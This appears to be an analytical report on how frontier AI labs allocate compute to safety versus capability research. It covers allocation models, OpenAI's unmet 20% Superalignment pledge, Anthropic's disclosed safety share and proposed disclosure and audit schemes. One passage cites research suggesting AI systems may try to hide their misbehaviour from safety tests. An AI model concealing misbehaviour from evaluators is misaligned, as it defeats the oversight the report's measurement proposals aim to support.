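A government that wanted more safety compute than companies choose would have to decide where the chips should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this decision. In the model, a lab divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk of catastrophe, subject to a cap on the services customers lose and a deadline for each new level of capability.

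A lab can get more compute for safety research by taking chips from customers or from capability research. Taking them from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking them from customers causes no such delay. The better source depends on how much customers would gain once the lab finishes its development. If they would gain a lot, they would lose a lot from delay, so the extra safety compute should come from customers' chips. If their gain is below a threshold, some should come from capability research as well.

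At Gan's baseline budget, moving customers' chips to safety, with more of the shift early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. The two results are closer than they look. The probability *P* depends on the total hazard *H*, the risk added up over the whole period, by the formula

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The hazard roughly halves in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in one and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the other. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how strongly safety compute reduces hazard in the model, which nobody has measured for real research. The 75 and 25 percent figures are also assumptions, not forecasts. Gan's comparison of the two sources is more useful than the probabilities because it shows what a regulator would need to know before choosing between them.

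### The constant-share argument

A company may be able to keep safety research on pace with capability research without giving it a larger share of resources. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50, or 5 percent, work on alignment. Agents then replace them and do the work of 100,000 people. If 5 percent of the agents' work still goes to alignment, alignment gets the work of 5,000 people, a hundredfold increase, and capability research grows by the same factor.

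The argument assumes that agents are equally good at both kinds of work. Without that assumption,

alignment labor ÷ capability labor = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × *r*

Here *s* is alignment's share of the inference compute used for research. The relative productivity *r* is the number of human-equivalent hours that agents produce per unit of compute on alignment work, divided by the same figure for capability work.

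Before automation, the ratio of alignment to capability work was 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. If agents are a third as productive on alignment as on capability work, giving alignment 5 percent of inference lowers the ratio to about 0.018. To restore the old ratio, *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) has to be three times as large, or 0.158, which makes *s* about 13.6 percent.

| Agents' productivity on alignment, relative to capability work | Alignment labor per 100 units of capability labor, at a 5% share | Share needed to keep the old ratio |
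|---|---|---|
| Twice | 10.5 | 2.6% |
| Equal | 5.3 | 5% |
| Half | 2.6 | 9.5% |
| A third | 1.8 | 13.6% |
| A tenth | 0.5 | 34.5% |

Even with a gap of a third, alignment research in this example gets the work of about 1,700 people instead of 50. Whether that is enough depends on what alignment research has to achieve. If one method would work for every later model, the total amount of labor matters most, and a 33-fold increase brings the discovery much closer. If each more capable model brings new problems, the ratio matters more, because faster capability research makes those problems arrive sooner. Even the old ratio might then be too low, since nobody has shown that it was enough before automation.

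### Whether agents are worse at alignment work

The main reason to expect a gap is that capability work is easier to score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior. An agent trying to make a model faster or better at math can usually tell within hours whether it has succeeded, while one trying to make a model honest can measure only how honest the model looks on the available tests.

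Companies also have a stronger incentive to make agents good at capability research, because the results contribute to the next product. They can train agents on many coding and machine-learning tasks, but they have fewer examples of good alignment research to train them on. This part of the gap could shrink if a developer put more effort into preparing alignment tasks for its agents.

There is little evidence from actual projects. The agents' success in the August 2026 study suggests that the gap may be small for alignment problems with good tests. The Princeton-led study covered only two papers, one close to alignment research and one on another subject, which is too few to say much about *r*.

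Extra labor may also help alignment research more than capability research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With R&D compute held fixed, a hundredfold increase in labor speeds up progress by a factor of 12.6. If alignment research depends more on labor and less on experiments, its labor exponent might be higher. With a hypothetical exponent of 0.8, even a 33-fold increase in labor would speed up alignment research by a factor of 16.5.

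In this example, agents are a third as productive on alignment as on capability research, but alignment still gains more. The ratio in the table compares labor, not results, so a falling ratio does not prove that alignment is falling behind. However, the value of 0.8 is a guess and would be too high for work that requires long runs of the largest models.

Keeping safety's share of research compute constant also requires the company to keep giving safety more chips as research grows. Tadepalli points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion. In the formula above, doubling the labor makes the next unit of R&D compute 46 percent more valuable, so a company would want to move chips from customers to research. If research grows from 50 to 60 percent of the chips while safety keeps the same number, safety's share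 of research falls from 5 to 4.2 percent.

After accounting for growth in Anthropic's R&D compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the company's recent research acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent. He concludes that regulations limiting R&D compute would be more effective than METR's estimate implies. His argument depends on the company's incentive, but it suggests that safety budgets will have to grow quickly just to keep their share.

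### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

The best-known promise to reserve a share of compute for safety work is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed the team's compute budget every quarter. Its researchers could also request extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

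Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence in the company. But another said the team had been short of chips from the start. In either case, the budget depended partly on having someone senior to argue for it.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. The team still published its research on weak-to-strong supervision, the same problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in April 2026, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage prevented more ambitious projects.

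One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20 percent it had pledged. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI might have claimed that a first-year share of 1 to 2 percent was on schedule if it had kept the team.

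The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Twenty percent of that is 20,600, or 1.2 percent of the 1.74 million it used at the end of 2025. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. Still, a fixed quantity soon becomes a small share of the total when a company's compute grows fourfold a year.

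Gan's model suggests that, among the constant-share rules tested, a company loses little by committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. If that is right, uncertainty about the research does little to justify a vague promise. A developer could commit a stated share of its current R&D compute to safety and report every quarter whether it had met that commitment.

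### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic seems to be the only leading developer that has published the share of its compute that goes to safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of three things Anthropic wants the public to be able to track. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that safety work received about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. The figures cover July 13 to 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

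Six percent could be a large number of chips. If half of Anthropic's compute went to research and development, as OpenAI's did in 2025, safety work would have received 3 percent of the total. That would be about 36,000 of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Safety's 12 percent share of AI-driven work is harder to interpret. If the R&D total includes AI-driven work, that work can use at most half of the compute, because 12 percent of half is already the full 6 percent that goes to safety. If it uses a quarter, safety gets 4 percent of the remaining compute. Safety therefore gets a larger share of AI-driven work than of other work, perhaps because Anthropic gives safety more agents, or because large training runs for new models count as capability work that isn't AI-driven. In the second case, the difference would not be evidence of how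 Anthropic divides its agents.

The 12 percent is close to the 13.6 percent in the worked example. This similarity can't show that Anthropic is keeping the old ratio, because the company has not published its share before automation or an estimate of *r*.

Anthropic calls both figures conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on experts than on chips. The figures cover a single week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics, which would make later figures more credible.

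There seems to be no published figure for the share of compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI used for safety work in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's estimates divide OpenAI's compute between research and customers, but they don't separate safety from capability research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

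### The chips from OpenAI's pause

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training over safety concerns. The pause could have freed chips for safety research, but OpenAI does not appear to have said how it used them.

The closest published evidence is from the week in August when new security restrictions freed chips from OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI used most of them for work on other models but did not say how much of that work was for safety. A company that frees chips will move them to whichever use it values most at that point, and unless it has made a commitment, its usual priorities will decide which use that is. This suggests that most of the work was not for safety.

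Some of the compute did go to safety in a broader sense. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring. If every 100 chip-hours of work needs another 20 for monitoring, the monitors use about 17 percent of the total. Monitoring may prevent harm, but researchers don't learn from it alone how to build a model that needs less monitoring. A company that counted monitoring as safety work could report a 17 percent share for those workloads without doing any alignment research.

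### Measuring whether safety keeps up

Chan and colleagues, several of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research in March 2026. Part of their aim was to find out whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. They recommend three metrics for this:

- **Tests of research ability.** Companies already test models on research tasks, but mostly on software engineering. Chan and colleagues want more tests based on safety work, such as interpretability and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), so that outsiders can compare progress in the two areas.
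- **Controlled trials.** These would compare people, AI systems, and teams of both on the same tasks. They would give the best evidence but cost the most, because companies would have to recruit skilled researchers.
- **Staff surveys.** Researchers would estimate how much AI speeds up each part of their work, and the company would compare the answers of its safety and pretraining teams. Surveys are cheap, but people can misjudge their own productivity.

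These metrics would help estimate *r*, the missing number in the constant-share argument. For example, if pretraining researchers reported working three times as fast with AI and safety researchers one and a half times as fast, *r* might be about a half. A company that started with a 5 percent safety share would then need about 9.5 percent to keep the old ratio. The estimate would be rough, because how fast people work with AI isn't the same as how productive agents are alone.

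Another of the 14 metrics is the distribution of compute, which Chan and colleagues think companies could collect fairly easily because they already track chip use closely. The suggested categories include pretraining, experiments, internal inference and serving customers, but not safety, so a company could publish the whole breakdown without revealing its safety share. Anthropic's two percentages are more useful for judging that share.

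A company may also be reluctant to publish the distribution, since it would show competitors how much compute the company has and how productively it uses it. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Those totals would show whether safety's share was rising or falling, but not which companies were responsible.

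In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose much more detailed public disclosure. Companies would log every workload, convert their different chips to a common unit and publish how they divide their compute, for example every two weeks. They would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that they had classified as not advancing capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the results. This is meant to verify that a company has slowed its capability research.

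Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with an invented company:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also supplies training data | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, research that doesn't advance capabilities gets 4 of the 68 points of research compute, or about 6 percent, which is close to the share Anthropic disclosed. But the definitions probably differ. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. A training method that makes a model both more honest and more useful would count as capability research, so Anthropic's share might be lower under their definition.

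By one estimate, strong auditing could limit the error in measuring how a company divides its compute to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to check for the slowdown in the same paper's example, where capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. But if the error means six percentage points of total compute, it is larger than the entire share for non-capability research. Such audits would be much better at detecting a broken promise to slow down than a broken promise to devote 5 percent of compute to alignment.

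A larger commitment would be easier to verify. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls on companies to give safety a quarter of their compute by the time a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. This is a weak basis for a number in AI, and ptd doesn't consider it enough. If the commitment applied to research compute, raising the share from 6 to 25 percent would increase *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) about fivefold. That would make up for agents being only a fifth as productive on alignment as on capability work.

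Chan and colleagues warn that even accurate metrics could lead companies to take more risks if safety research appears to be keeping up. Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend might appear too late for anyone to respond.

### Researchers outside the companies

Universities and nonprofits also do alignment research, and they don't depend on how a developer divides its chips. But they have to pay for inference, usually at API prices that include the developer's profit, or rely on grants and free credits.

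The difference in scale is much larger than the difference in price. At the August study's cost of $4 an hour, a hypothetical $100,000 grant would buy 25,000 agent-hours. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported would use up those hours in 50 minutes.

The cost of running large models also keeps many researchers outside the industry from pursuing advanced safety research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page. The nonprofit offers them free use of a cluster of 80 A100 chips. An A100 has roughly a third of the peak speed of an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to about 25 H100s. One of the August study's larger runs used 96 H100s, almost four times as many, for a week.

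Outside researchers can still do useful work on small models. Many university groups could afford the $960 in tokens and modest amount of chip time that the August study spent on each known failure. Inference isn't always their limit, since both agents in the Princeton-led study left most of their API credit unspent.

The largest disadvantage for outside researchers is probably their limited access to the newest models. They usually can't repeat a developer's training or study a model before its release, so they may miss failures that small open models don't show. A group that depends on free credits from the company it studies also has to worry about losing them.

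Alignment research by outside groups could also make the disclosed figures misleading. When a university pays to run agents on alignment research, Dean and Larsen's categories would count that compute as serving customers, so the developer's reported safety share would omit some of the alignment research done on its own chips. The share also wouldn't reflect how the developer spends the revenue, which could pay for more capability research.
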